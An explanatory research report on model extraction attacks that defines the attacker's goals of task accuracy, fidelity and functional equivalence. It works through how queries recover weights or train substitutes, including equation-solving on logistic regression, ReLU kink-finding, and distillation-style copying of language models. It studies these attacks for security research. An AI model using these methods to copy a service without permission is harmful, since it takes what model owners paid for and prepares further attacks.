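# Attacker goals in model extraction: task accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

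## What it means to extract a model

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack on a machine-learning model that its owner keeps private but lets other people use. The attacker sends inputs to the model, collects the outputs and builds a copy from them, without seeing the original's internals. The copy may do the same job about as well, repeat the original's mistakes too, or compute exactly the same function. Someone who wants free predictions can use a less exact copy than someone who wants to study the original's weak spots, so whether an extraction succeeded depends on what the attacker wanted the copy for.

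### Models, weights and queries

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of an email, and returns an output, such as a category. Its architecture and weights determine that function. The architecture is the general form of the calculation, such as how many layers of arithmetic a neural network has and how they connect. The weights are the numbers used in the calculation, including the constants that each layer adds (called biases). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. The same architecture can sort tumours or holiday photos, depending on the weights.

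Someone with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights. They can run it offline without limit, look at the intermediate values, and calculate exactly how the output changes with the input. Someone with black-box access can only query the model by sending inputs and reading the outputs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues compared five machine-learning services and found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered only predictions, while BigML and PredictionIO also let users download models. Google let model owners charge other users for predictions, at a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

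In this report, extraction means an attack that starts from queries to the model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, explicitly distinguishes this from stealing the stored model file from a server. Surveys often also count as extraction attacks that measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs the model, but those need some access to the hardware.

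The model under attack is the victim. It is called an oracle when only the outputs it returns for given inputs matter. The model that the attacker trains on the victim's answers is the substitute. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on stealing models and preventing it, found that authors also call the victim a target, secret or mentor model, and the substitute a knockoff, clone, student or copycat.

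Attackers often want a copy of a model because it helps them carry out two further attacks. One uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies them. The other is membership inference, an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Both are generally easier with white-box access, and a good copy gives the attacker white-box access to a model that resembles the victim.

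### What the oracle returns

How much an attacker learns from one query depends on what comes back. Suppose the victim sorts animal photographs into four classes, and the attacker sends it a picture of a cat. The network's last layer computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and for this picture they are 3.0 for cat, 2.0 for fox, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for horse. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

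probability of class *i* = exp(logit *i*) / sum of exp(logit *j*) over all classes *j*

The service can then pass on as much or as little of this as its owner likes.

| Output type | Answer for the cat picture |
|---|---|
| Hard label | cat |
| Top two scores | cat 65.7%, fox 24.2% |
| All probabilities | cat 65.7%, fox 24.2%, dog 8.9%, horse 1.2% |
| Logits | cat 3.0, fox 2.0, dog 1.0, horse −1.0 |

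Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, use the same ranking of how much output the attacker sees, but add a level where the attacker sees the top label and its score but no other scores. They expect attackers to do better when they see more of the output.

Some increases in output detail give the attacker much more information than others. Going from all probabilities to logits adds very little, because the ratio of two probabilities already gives the difference between their logits. Only the common level is missing, since adding 10 to all four logits leaves the probabilities the same. Going from a hard label to scores adds a great deal. Brightening a few pixels of the cat picture shifts all the probabilities a little, which gives the attacker some information about the weights. The hard label stays "cat" until the picture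 crosses the decision boundary, the border in input space where the winning class changes, so an attacker with only hard labels has to search for that boundary. Rounding has a similar but milder effect, since a score with two decimal places hides smaller changes.

Language models fit this scheme roughly. At each step the model computes scores over a large vocabulary of word fragments, and the service picks one fragment and shows it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes types of query access partly by whether the reply includes log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the softmax computes from those scores. A chatbot that returns only text is closer to the hard-label end, and the service often picks the fragment partly at random, which complicates extraction further.

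### Training a substitute

Most published attacks train a substitute. The attacker gathers inputs, sends each to the victim, stores the answer, and then trains a model of their own on the pairs as though the victim's answers were the correct ones. The usual training objective is the cross-entropy, which for one input is

loss = − sum over classes *k* of *y*ₖ log *q*ₖ

where *y*ₖ is the probability the victim gave to class *k* and *q*ₖ is the substitute's. Training pushes the *q*s towards the *y*s. For the cat picture, an ordinary training set would have a 1 for cat and zeros elsewhere. The attacker's set has 0.657, 0.242, 0.089 and 0.012, so the substitute also picks up that this cat looks a bit foxy and hardly at all like a horse. If the service returns only hard labels, the attacker is back to ones and zeros, except that the 1 goes wherever the victim put it, including when the victim was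 wrong.

The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture, although a network too small for the job will make a poor copy. The choice of inputs also matters. Tramèr and colleagues tried three strategies against victims that returned only labels. The simplest sent random points. Another varied an input along a line until the label flipped, to collect points close to the victim's decision boundary. The most efficient strategy trained a draft substitute, queried the victim on the points where the draft's predictions were least certain, then retrained the draft and repeated the process. Against simple two-class models with about 40 weights on average, this strategy took an average of 827 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the victim on more than 99% of tested inputs.

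This is the same procedure as distillation, a technique that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced for training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is often a smaller, cheaper model meant to behave much like the teacher. Distillation commonly softens the teacher's probabilities first, by raising each to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the "temperature", and rescaling them to sum to one. At *T* = 2, the probabilities for the cat picture become about 47% cat and 29% fox, and the smaller probabilities have more influence on training. An attacker who can see the probabilities can soften them in the same way.

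Extraction differs from ordinary distillation in permission and in what the person doing it has to work with. A company that distils its own model has the weights and the training data, and can run the teacher as often as its hardware allows. An attacker pays per query and may have to guess what kind of inputs the victim trained on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three competitors of copying capabilities from its Claude models, but calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading labs routinely distil their own models for customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for systematic use of a model's outputs or reasoning, without permission, to train, reproduce or improve another model. This definition is broader than extraction because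 it includes cases where a lab uses a rival's answers to make its own model better at mathematics, and may not care whether the two models agree about anything else.

### Solving for the weights

The alternative is to treat the victim's outputs as equations and the weights as unknowns. The cleanest case is logistic regression, a simple two-class model that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant β, and squashes the total *t* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). That formula runs backwards: from a probability *p* one gets *t* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Every query therefore gives one linear equation,

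*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d *x*_d + β = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and *d* + 1 suitably chosen queries determine all *d* + 1 unknowns.

If the model has two features, the attacker needs three queries. Suppose the service returns 0.6225 for (0, 0). The left side is then β, so β = 0.5. If (1, 0) returns 0.9241, which converts to 2.5, then *w*₁ = 2. If (0, 1) returns 0.3775, which converts to −0.5, then *w*₂ = −1. The attacker now has the model itself, up to rounding, without training anything or needing realistic inputs. Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on every two-class dataset in their collection. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the victim models on every tested input. At Google's prices, each attack would have cost less than ten cents, regardless of how much the owner had paid for training data.

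Neural networks are harder because their equations are not linear. Most work on recovering their weights deals with networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit takes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

A ReLU unit with *z* = 2*x* − 1 outputs zero until *x* reaches 0.5 and then rises with slope 2. A network of these units is piecewise linear, with kinks where a unit switches on or off. These kinks make direct recovery of the weights possible, because an attacker who finds one and measures how the slope changes across it learns something about the weights of a single unit.

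Training and solving can overlap. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a small neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown weights, and described the attack as equation-solving. They could not invert the equations, so they used gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment normally used to train networks, to search for weights that fitted the victim's probabilities. With 2,225 queries the copy agreed with the victim on 98.68% of test inputs, and with 11,125 on 99.96%. Even so, gradient descent can settle on weights that fit the answers well without matching the victim everywhere. Oliynyk and colleagues class this attack as theft of the learned weights, while Jagielski and colleagues class it as learning.

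### From spam filters to prediction services

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), the earliest work in this line, considers a spammer who can send test messages to a filter and see which get through. The spammer wants a message that passes the filter with as few changes as possible, because each altered word makes the sales pitch a little worse. Lowd and Meek state explicitly that the spammer's goal is "not to perfectly model the classifier".

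The filter is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and changes the blocked one towards the other, one feature at a time, until it passes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change gives the weight's sign. The attacker can set the size of this weight to 1, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change any of the filter's decisions. The attacker then adjusts that feature until the message is almost exactly on the threshold, changes the feature by one unit, and measures how far each other feature has to move to bring the message back to the threshold. A feature with weight 4 has to move only a quarter of a unit. These measurements give all the relative weights, to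 any precision the attacker wants, given enough queries.

That works when features vary continuously. When they are all yes-or-no, such as whether a word appears, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. But if every change counts equally, a spammer who doesn't know most of the model's weights can still use a reasonable number of queries to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

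Tramèr and colleagues took the problem to commercial prediction services and made the copy itself the goal. Their attacker wants a model that agrees with the victim on close to 100% of some set of inputs, whether to avoid paying for queries, to learn about private training data, or to evade a detector. This was easier than earlier theory had assumed, because the services returned precise confidence scores along with the label. The team attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, and copied an Amazon digit classifier with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. A decision tree on BigML took 1,150 queries. A tree's output is constant across each leaf, which leaves no equations to solve, so the attack used the confidence score to identify the leaf and varied the features to find its boundaries. Withholding the scores would have increased the number of queries needed but not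 prevented extraction. On two-class linear models, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 label-only queries on average, some 50 times as many as equation-solving.

According to a footnote in the same paper, a copy can predict the true labels better than the victim does and still match the victim poorly. Such a copy would satisfy a thief who wants a working product, but not one who wants a stand-in for the victim. Jagielski and colleagues based their account of extraction on this distinction and sorted earlier attacks by goal. They put Lowd and Meek's attack under functional equivalence because of what it recovers, even though its inventors had a different purpose in mind. Functional equivalence is the strictest goal open to an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs.

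Some sources still use "functionally equivalent" loosely. NIST describes a functionally equivalent model as one that differs from the original but performs similarly at the task, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a "functionally equivalent copy" as the aim of substitute training in general. By NIST's wording, a victim model and a copy that each get a different tenth of inputs wrong are equivalent, even though they disagree on a fifth of all inputs.

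## Three goals and how they are defined

Jagielski and colleagues defined each of the three goals with a formula, which later papers mostly reuse or adapt. Below, *f* is the victim, *g* is the copy, and label(*f*(*x*)) is the class that *f* scores highest on input *x*.

### The formulas

Task accuracy compares the copy's answers with the truth:

task accuracy = Pr[label(*g*(*x*)) = *y*], where (*x*, *y*) comes from *D*

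*D* is the task distribution, the source of real inputs and their correct answers. For a model that classifies tumours, it might be the scans that arrive at a hospital, each with a confirmed diagnosis. The formula doesn't include the victim, so a model that the attacker trained on other data, without sending any queries, could score just as well. The victim's accuracy matters only as the target to match or exceed. Jagielski and colleagues rank task accuracy as the easiest of the three goals, because the copy doesn't have to reproduce the victim's mistakes.

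Fidelity compares the copy's answers with the victim's:

fidelity = Pr[*S*(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) = 1], where *x* comes from *E*

*E* is the evaluation distribution, from which the attacker draws inputs to compare the two models. *S* is a similarity function that returns 1 if two outputs count as the same and 0 otherwise. Jagielski and colleagues use only label agreement, where two outputs count as the same if they have the same predicted class. Unlike the formula for task accuracy, this one doesn't use the correct answers. Anyone who can query the victim can therefore measure fidelity on any inputs they like, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out in their 2023 survey.

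The choice of *S* can change how closely a copy appears to match the victim. Suppose that for the cat picture from the previous section, where the victim's logits were 3, 2, 1 and −1, a copy's logits are exactly twice as large. Both models predict "cat", so label agreement is perfect. But the copy gives "cat" a probability of 86.7%, compared with the victim's 65.7%. Tramèr and colleagues measured gaps like this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here it is 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1.

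The choice of *E* matters at least as much. Tramèr and colleagues measured label agreement both on ordinary test data and on 10,000 points spread evenly over the whole input space, because a copy can do well on one and badly on the other. They called the result "extraction accuracy", a misleading name for what is now called fidelity, since it doesn't depend on the correct answers.

Functional equivalence drops the distribution altogether:

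*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*

*X* is the set of all possible inputs. For an image classifier, that means every arrangement of pixels, including static and other images nobody would ever send. A functionally equivalent copy has a fidelity of 1 for every choice of *E* and *S*. Jagielski and colleagues blur the distinction between fidelity and functional equivalence a little in their abstract by describing fidelity as matching the victim "on any input". The formula is the safer guide, because nobody can compute it without first choosing the inputs.

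### Testing for equivalence

Nobody can test equivalence by trying every input, and Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even for someone who has both sets of weights. (NIST cites them for a different claim, that extracting an equivalent model is NP-hard.) Researchers who aim for equivalence therefore work with weaker versions that they can measure.

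The best known is by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

Pr[|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for inputs *x* from that set. ε limits how far apart the two outputs may be, and δ limits how often they may be further apart than that. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the copy's score is within 0.001 of the victim's on all but one input in a billion. Setting both to zero brings back exact equivalence on the set. An error of 0.001 can still flip a label, but only where the victim's own scores are almost tied. This is a much stricter standard than label agreement on test data, particularly since Carlini and colleagues apply it to every input whose features lie between 0 and 1, realistic or not.

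It also assumes that the attacker can see the scores. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) considers an oracle that returns only hard labels. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes no label, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot determine the logits exactly. Functional equivalence therefore depends on what the oracle returns. A copy with doubled logits is equivalent to the victim for an attacker who sees only labels, but an attacker who sees probabilities can tell the two apart.

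Ito and colleagues define hard-label equivalence as agreement on at least 1 − ε of the inputs from a stated distribution, which is the same as fidelity measured by label agreement. In their experiments, the victim models classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the distribution is Gaussian noise. Noise is a reasonable choice for checking that a copy matches the victim away from its usual data, but it doesn't directly show how often the two agree on digits.

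The opposite mistake is to test only on realistic inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its own outputs, notes that a copied decision tree can score high fidelity on natural data while lacking branches that no input in the data reaches. It recommends also testing on evenly spread points whenever a paper claims functional recovery. This helps detect missing branches only if they cover a large enough share of the input space. If two models differ on a millionth of the space, 10,000 random points will miss the difference about 99% of the time.

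### Exact weights as a limiting case

A still stricter goal would be to recover the victim's architecture and all its weights. Jagielski and colleagues call this exact extraction and describe it as a strawman. It is impossible for ReLU networks because many different weight settings compute the same function. For instance, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes no output. Queries cannot distinguish such networks, so an attacker can at best find some member of the victim's equivalence class. This is enough for most purposes, since every member gives the same outputs.

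The result doesn't hold for machine-learning models in general, although NIST's taxonomy reports it as if it did. In the logistic regression from the previous section, three queries gave the attacker all three of the victim's parameters, because no other values produce the same probabilities. If that service had returned only labels, the attacker could have recovered the weights only up to a common factor, as Lowd and Meek did. So exact extraction is the same as functional equivalence when the function determines the weights, and impossible from queries alone when it doesn't.

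### Three copies of one victim

Suppose a victim sorts 100 inputs into two classes and gets 90 right. Copy A corrects five of the victim's errors and repeats the other five. Copy B repeats all ten errors. Copy C corrects all ten but gets ten other inputs wrong.

| | Both right | Only victim right | Only copy right | Both wrong | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
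| Copy B | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Copy C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 80% |

Copy A is the most accurate and Copy B the most faithful.

To see how far accuracy and fidelity can come apart in general, let *a* be the victim's accuracy, *b* the copy's, and *r* the share of inputs that both get right. The victim alone is right on *a* − *r* of the inputs, and the copy alone on *b* − *r*. With two classes, these are exactly the inputs on which they disagree, because two models that are both wrong must have picked the same wrong class. So

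fidelity = 1 − (*a* − *r*) − (*b* − *r*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*r*

The overlap *r* can't be larger than the smaller of *a* and *b*. Putting that in gives a maximum fidelity of 1 − |*a* − *b*|. Nor can *r* be smaller than *a* + *b* − 1, because two groups that add up to more than the whole must overlap by at least the excess. Putting that in gives the minimum:

*a* + *b* − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |*a* − *b*|

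Copies A and B have fidelity at the upper limit for their accuracies, and Copy C has fidelity at the lower limit. Both limits also hold with more than two classes, but *r* then no longer determines the fidelity, because the victim can mistake a cat for a fox while the copy mistakes it for a dog. If the two accuracies add up to less than 1, the lower limit is negative and gives no information.

These limits are well known outside security research, in work on churn, the share of answers that change when a company replaces a deployed model with a newer version. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, which is equivalent to the lower limit on fidelity. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and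 91%, which may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of inputs.

Equally accurate models can get different things right in practice, not only in a theoretical worst case. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves, made by storing the weights in fewer bits. The two versions usually answered different sets of questions correctly, even where overall accuracy held steady. The compressed models were made from the original's weights, which an attacker with only query access never sees.

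The upper limit on fidelity also means that the copy's accuracy differs from the victim's by at most 1 − fidelity. For example, a copy with 98% fidelity to a victim that is 90% accurate must be between 88% and 92% accurate. Knowing both models' accuracies narrows the range of possible fidelity less. If both are 90% accurate, fidelity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

A fidelity score also needs a baseline. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared the mistakes of people and image classifiers, and calculated how often two decision makers would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were unrelated:

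expected overlap = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Two models that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors would be expected to agree 82% of the time. Copy C, with a fidelity of 80%, agrees with the victim slightly less often than that. Geirhos and colleagues correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the expected agreement and rescales the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Copy A then scores 0.64, Copy B scores 1 and Copy C scores −0.11. Kappa may still overstate an attacker's success, because separately trained models don't make unrelated errors. Geirhos and colleagues also found that image classifiers with quite different architectures tended to fail on the same pictures. A copy could therefore reach 85% fidelity to a victim that is 90% accurate without learning anything from the queries.

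### When the goals conflict

If the victim is always right, then *a* = 1, both limits equal *b*, and fidelity equals accuracy. This holds only if the attacker measures both on the same inputs and defines similarity as label agreement. Functional equivalence is still a harder goal, because it also requires matching the victim on inputs outside the real data, where the victim's perfect accuracy doesn't determine its outputs.

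Jagielski and colleagues say that accuracy and fidelity conflict when the victim is imperfect, but the example shows how limited the conflict is, at least when fidelity is measured by label agreement. On the 90 inputs that the victim gets right, an attacker seeking accuracy and one seeking fidelity want the same answer. They differ only on the other ten, where each error the copy corrects lowers its agreement with the victim by one input. Only an attacker who wants to exceed the victim's accuracy has to give up fidelity. One who is content to match it could accept Copy B.

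If the victim model is 99% accurate, task accuracy and fidelity conflict on 1% of inputs. Those inputs may still matter a great deal, because an attacker trying to get malware past a detector is looking for the files it gets wrong.

The goals can diverge more for language models, because a correct answer can take many forms. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six ways of copying a language model with a budget of 1,000 queries. It measured capability by accuracy on six tasks, and fidelity by BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are using another language model's representations of words. QEDKS, which trains the copy on the victim's complete replies, had the highest fidelity but not the highest accuracy. Model Leeching keeps only the answer from each reply. Its copy came close to the best accuracy but had the lowest fidelity of the six, because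 a copy can learn to answer "Paris" without learning how the victim would have phrased the reply. A copy can therefore be accurate but unfaithful even on questions that the victim gets right, which can't happen when the output is a single label.

### Why attackers want each goal

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives, pairing theft with task accuracy and reconnaissance with fidelity. A thief wants to benefit from the data, design and training that the owner paid for, without paying for them. An attacker doing reconnaissance copies the model to prepare a later attack on the original or on its training data.

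In a blog post, *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020), Jagielski and Papernot illustrate how attackers' motives correspond to accuracy and fidelity with three straight lines drawn through a scatter of crosses and dots. The victim's line misclassifies four points. A second line reproduces all of the victim's classifications, including the mistakes, and a third classifies every point correctly. They expect an attacker motivated by theft to prefer the third line, for its accuracy, and one motivated by reconnaissance to prefer the second, for its fidelity. Neither line is functionally equivalent to the victim's, since a new point between it and the victim's line would be classified differently.

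*Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) later matched the same two motives to the same two goals. It deals with models that classify items in a network, such as users of a social platform.

The pairing is a sensible first approximation, but some thieves will want fidelity. For example, a lender that pays for each query to a credit-scoring model might replace it with a stolen copy. To the lender's customers, this is a model update. Watson-Daniels and colleagues warn that an update can lead to refusals for applicants whom the old model would have approved, even if the new model is more accurate on average. In medicine, an update can change a particular patient's treatment. A thief who already relies on the victim's answers may well prefer Copy B to Copy A, while one launching a new product has no old decisions to stay consistent with and would take Copy A.

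An attacker who cares only about accuracy may still have to aim for fidelity. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, and the attacker may be querying the victim model because they have none. A substitute trained in the usual way learns to reproduce the victim's answers, whatever the attacker's motive. If the victim is accurate, a high-fidelity copy will be too. For example, if the victim is right on 90% of a set of inputs and the copy agrees with it on 97% of them, the copy is right on at least 87%.

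An attacker who extracts a model to build adversarial examples rarely needs fidelity everywhere. The attacker needs to know where the victim's decision boundary lies near realistic inputs, and agreement elsewhere is of little use. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) state in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that their method of choosing queries is designed to approximate the victim's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximise the substitute's accuracy. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they use each draft of the substitute to choose the next queries. They start with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and query the victim for labels. They then shift each image slightly in a direction that quickly changes the draft's score for the victim's label, and query the victim on the shifted images too. When they queried the victim on random noise instead,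 the substitutes failed to learn.

Overall fidelity on ordinary data is a poor guide for such an attacker. If few photographs lie near the boundary, a copy can agree with the victim on nearly all of them and still put the boundary in the wrong place.

A membership inference attacker looks at how confident the victim is about a record, so a copy with the right labels but the wrong probabilities could mislead them. The copy with doubled logits, for example, would make the victim look more confident than it is. For this attack, Jagielski and colleagues suggest evaluating the copy on natural data, including outliers. "Fidelity" thus covers several different needs, and an attacker's motive becomes a definite goal only once *E* and *S* are also chosen.

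The remaining pairing is functional equivalence with white-box inspection. Neural networks sometimes encode facts unrelated to their task, which researchers call overlearning. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs might also encode who they are. Jagielski and colleagues argue that an attacker with an equivalent copy could look for such facts in the copy's internal values. This goes a little beyond their definition of functional equivalence, which concerns only outputs. Two networks can compute the same function by different steps, in which case the copy's internals may reveal little about the victim's. The argument works if the networks differ only in the order and scale of their hidden units, because the copy then encodes the same information as the original.

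### Effectiveness and consistency

Oliynyk and colleagues divide the goals differently in their 2023 survey. They first separate attacks on a model's exact properties from attempts to approximate its behaviour. The exact properties are the learned weights, the architecture, and the training hyperparameters, which are the settings the owner chose before training. Attempts to approximate behaviour aim either to match the victim's effectiveness or to make predictions consistent with the victim's. The survey divides consistency further by whether the test uses real data or adversarial examples.

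| Jagielski and colleagues | Oliynyk and colleagues | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Same level of effectiveness | Accuracy |
| Fidelity on ordinary data | Consistent predictions on real data | Fidelity |
| Fidelity on altered data | Consistent predictions on adversarial examples | Transferability |
| Functional equivalence | No separate goal; stealing the weights achieves it | Distance between the victim's weights and the copy's |
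| Not included | Stealing the architecture or training hyperparameters | Distance between the true and recovered values |

The motives are nearly the same in both schemes. Oliynyk and colleagues list exploiting a copy and "opening" the black box for further attacks, but they extend the first motive to partial copies. An attacker might, for instance, steal a novel architecture and train it for an entirely different task. The definitions by Jagielski and colleagues don't cover this attacker, who doesn't care about the victim model's outputs.

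The drawback is that functional equivalence is no longer a separate goal. Oliynyk and colleagues treat identical behaviour as an automatic result of recovering the weights, and report that researchers most often measure recovery by the absolute difference between the true and stolen values. Applied literally, that measure would fail a perfect copy whose hidden units were in a different order. Anyone using it on a neural network therefore has to align the units and their scales first.

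The survey also assigns goals differently, according to the measures each paper reports. Oliynyk and colleagues put papers that report accuracy under effectiveness, those that report fidelity or transferability under consistency, and those that report both kinds under both. This makes sorting a large literature practical, but it records what researchers measured, which may not be what a real attacker would want. There may be no better option. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction explicitly set out what the attacker knows, can do and wants. They had to infer most of this from the experiments, and they again recorded goals as some combination of accuracy, fidelity and transferability.

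Treating transferability as a separate goal is the most useful change, although it is closely related to fidelity. Suppose both models label a picture correctly, and the attacker alters it until the copy mislabels it. With two classes, the victim also mislabels the altered picture exactly when the two models agree, so transferability is fidelity measured on adversarial examples. With more classes, the two measures can differ. If the copy labels an altered picture of a cat as a fox and the victim labels it as a dog, the attack has transferred even though the models disagree.

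A researcher can measure ordinary fidelity by testing every copy on the same inputs, fixed in advance. Transferability is measured with adversarial examples made on the copy itself, so the inputs differ between copies, and larger alterations to them generally raise the score. A higher transferability score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a closer copy.

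## Theory: many networks compute the same function

All the weight settings in a victim's equivalence class give the same answers, so queries cannot show which one the victim has. A symmetry is a change from one setting in the class to another. A network's symmetries therefore determine the most that queries can reveal about its weights.

### Permutation and scaling

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and the output

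3·ReLU(2*x* − 4) + 5·ReLU(*x* + 1)

Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights into and out of them, only changes the order in which the next layer adds their outputs. This permutation symmetry holds for any type of unit, as long as all the units in the layer are the same type. A layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion possible orders.

Scaling symmetry, the doubling and halving described in the previous section, is more specific to ReLUs. For example,

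3·ReLU(2*x* − 4) = 6·ReLU(*x* − 2)

At *x* = 5 both sides are 18, and at *x* = 1 both are 0. ReLU(*cz*) = *c*·ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*, because multiplying *z* by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Since *c* can be any positive number, even this tiny network has infinitely many equivalent weight settings.

A negative factor changes the function. With *c* = −1, the unit 3·ReLU(2*x* − 4) would become −3·ReLU(−2*x* + 4), which gives 0 instead of 18 at *x* = 5, and −12 instead of 0 at *x* = 0. Both units have their kink at *x* = 2, but the original is active to the right of it and the altered one to the left, so an attacker who has found a kink still has to work out on which side the unit is active.

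To compare two sets of weights, researchers first convert both to a standard, or canonical, form. Ito and colleagues rescale each hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1, and adjust its bias and the next layer to match. The unit above then becomes 6·ReLU(*x* − 2). *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) also rescaled the units and matched their order before measuring how far the recovered weights were from the true ones.

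Another option is to describe the network by numbers that scaling doesn't affect. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, and treat each bias as the start of its own path. For 3·ReLU(2*x* − 4), the products are 2·3 = 6 and −4·3 = −12. 6·ReLU(*x* − 2) gives the same products, 1·6 = 6 and −2·6 = −12. But the failed version with *c* = −1 also gives 6 and −12, so identifying the unit requires the signs of its weights as well as the products.

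### Hidden symmetries

Permutation and scaling aren't the only possibilities. For all *x* and *y*,

ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*y*) + ReLU(−*x* − *y*) = ReLU(−*x*) + ReLU(−*y*) + ReLU(*x* + *y*)

Because ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*) = *t* for every *t*, the left side minus the right side is *x* + *y* + (−*x* − *y*) = 0.

Every unit on the right is a reversed version of one on the left. Neither positive scaling nor reordering can reverse a unit, so this is a different symmetry. It holds only if the three leftover terms cancel exactly. If the first unit on each side had an outgoing weight of 1.01, the two sides would differ by 0.01*x*.

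Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, credit Petzka and colleagues with proving that permutation and scaling are the only symmetries for almost all weight settings of networks with one hidden layer. "Almost all" means that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, have zero probability of being an exception.

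With two hidden layers, extra symmetries can arise without a coincidence. The second hidden layer receives the outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative. If *u* and *v* are two such outputs, the unit ReLU(−*u* − *v* − 1) is zero for every input. Changing this dead unit's incoming weights slightly, or its outgoing weights by any amount, has no effect on the network's output. Such units aren't especially rare in small networks. If each weight and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that a second-layer unit's incoming weights and bias are all negative is one in eight with two incoming weights and one in 2,048 with ten.

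Units that are always on cause ambiguity too. ReLU(*u* + *v* + 1) equals ReLU(*u* + *v*) + 1, and the next layer's bias can absorb the 1. An always-on unit can even compensate for the reversal of another unit. When *u* and *v* are at least zero,

ReLU(*u* − *v*) + ReLU(2*u* + 2*v*) = ReLU(*v* − *u*) + ReLU(3*u* + *v*)

For example, both sides equal 6 when *u* = 1 and *v* = 2. Unlike the identity with *x* and *y*, this one can be kept true after small changes to the weights on the left by slightly adjusting the weights on the right. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found this kind of exchange in the second hidden layer.

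Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetry" for anything beyond permutation and scaling. They describe four mechanisms, one of which is the dead unit. In another, two units in consecutive layers are never on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect. Consider

ReLU(1 − ReLU(*x*) + *w*·ReLU(*x* − 2))

The outer unit is on only when *x* is below 1, and the inner unit ReLU(*x* − 2) only when *x* is above 2. Any *w* up to 1 gives the same function, so no attacker could find out whether *w* is 0.9 or −50. (A *w* above 1 would switch the outer unit back on for large *x*.)

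The same formula shows another mechanism, in which a later layer flattens detail that earlier layers created. Replacing ReLU(*x* − 2) with ReLU(*x* − 3) moves the inner unit's kink from *x* = 2 to *x* = 3, but the outer unit is off at both points, so the output stays the same.

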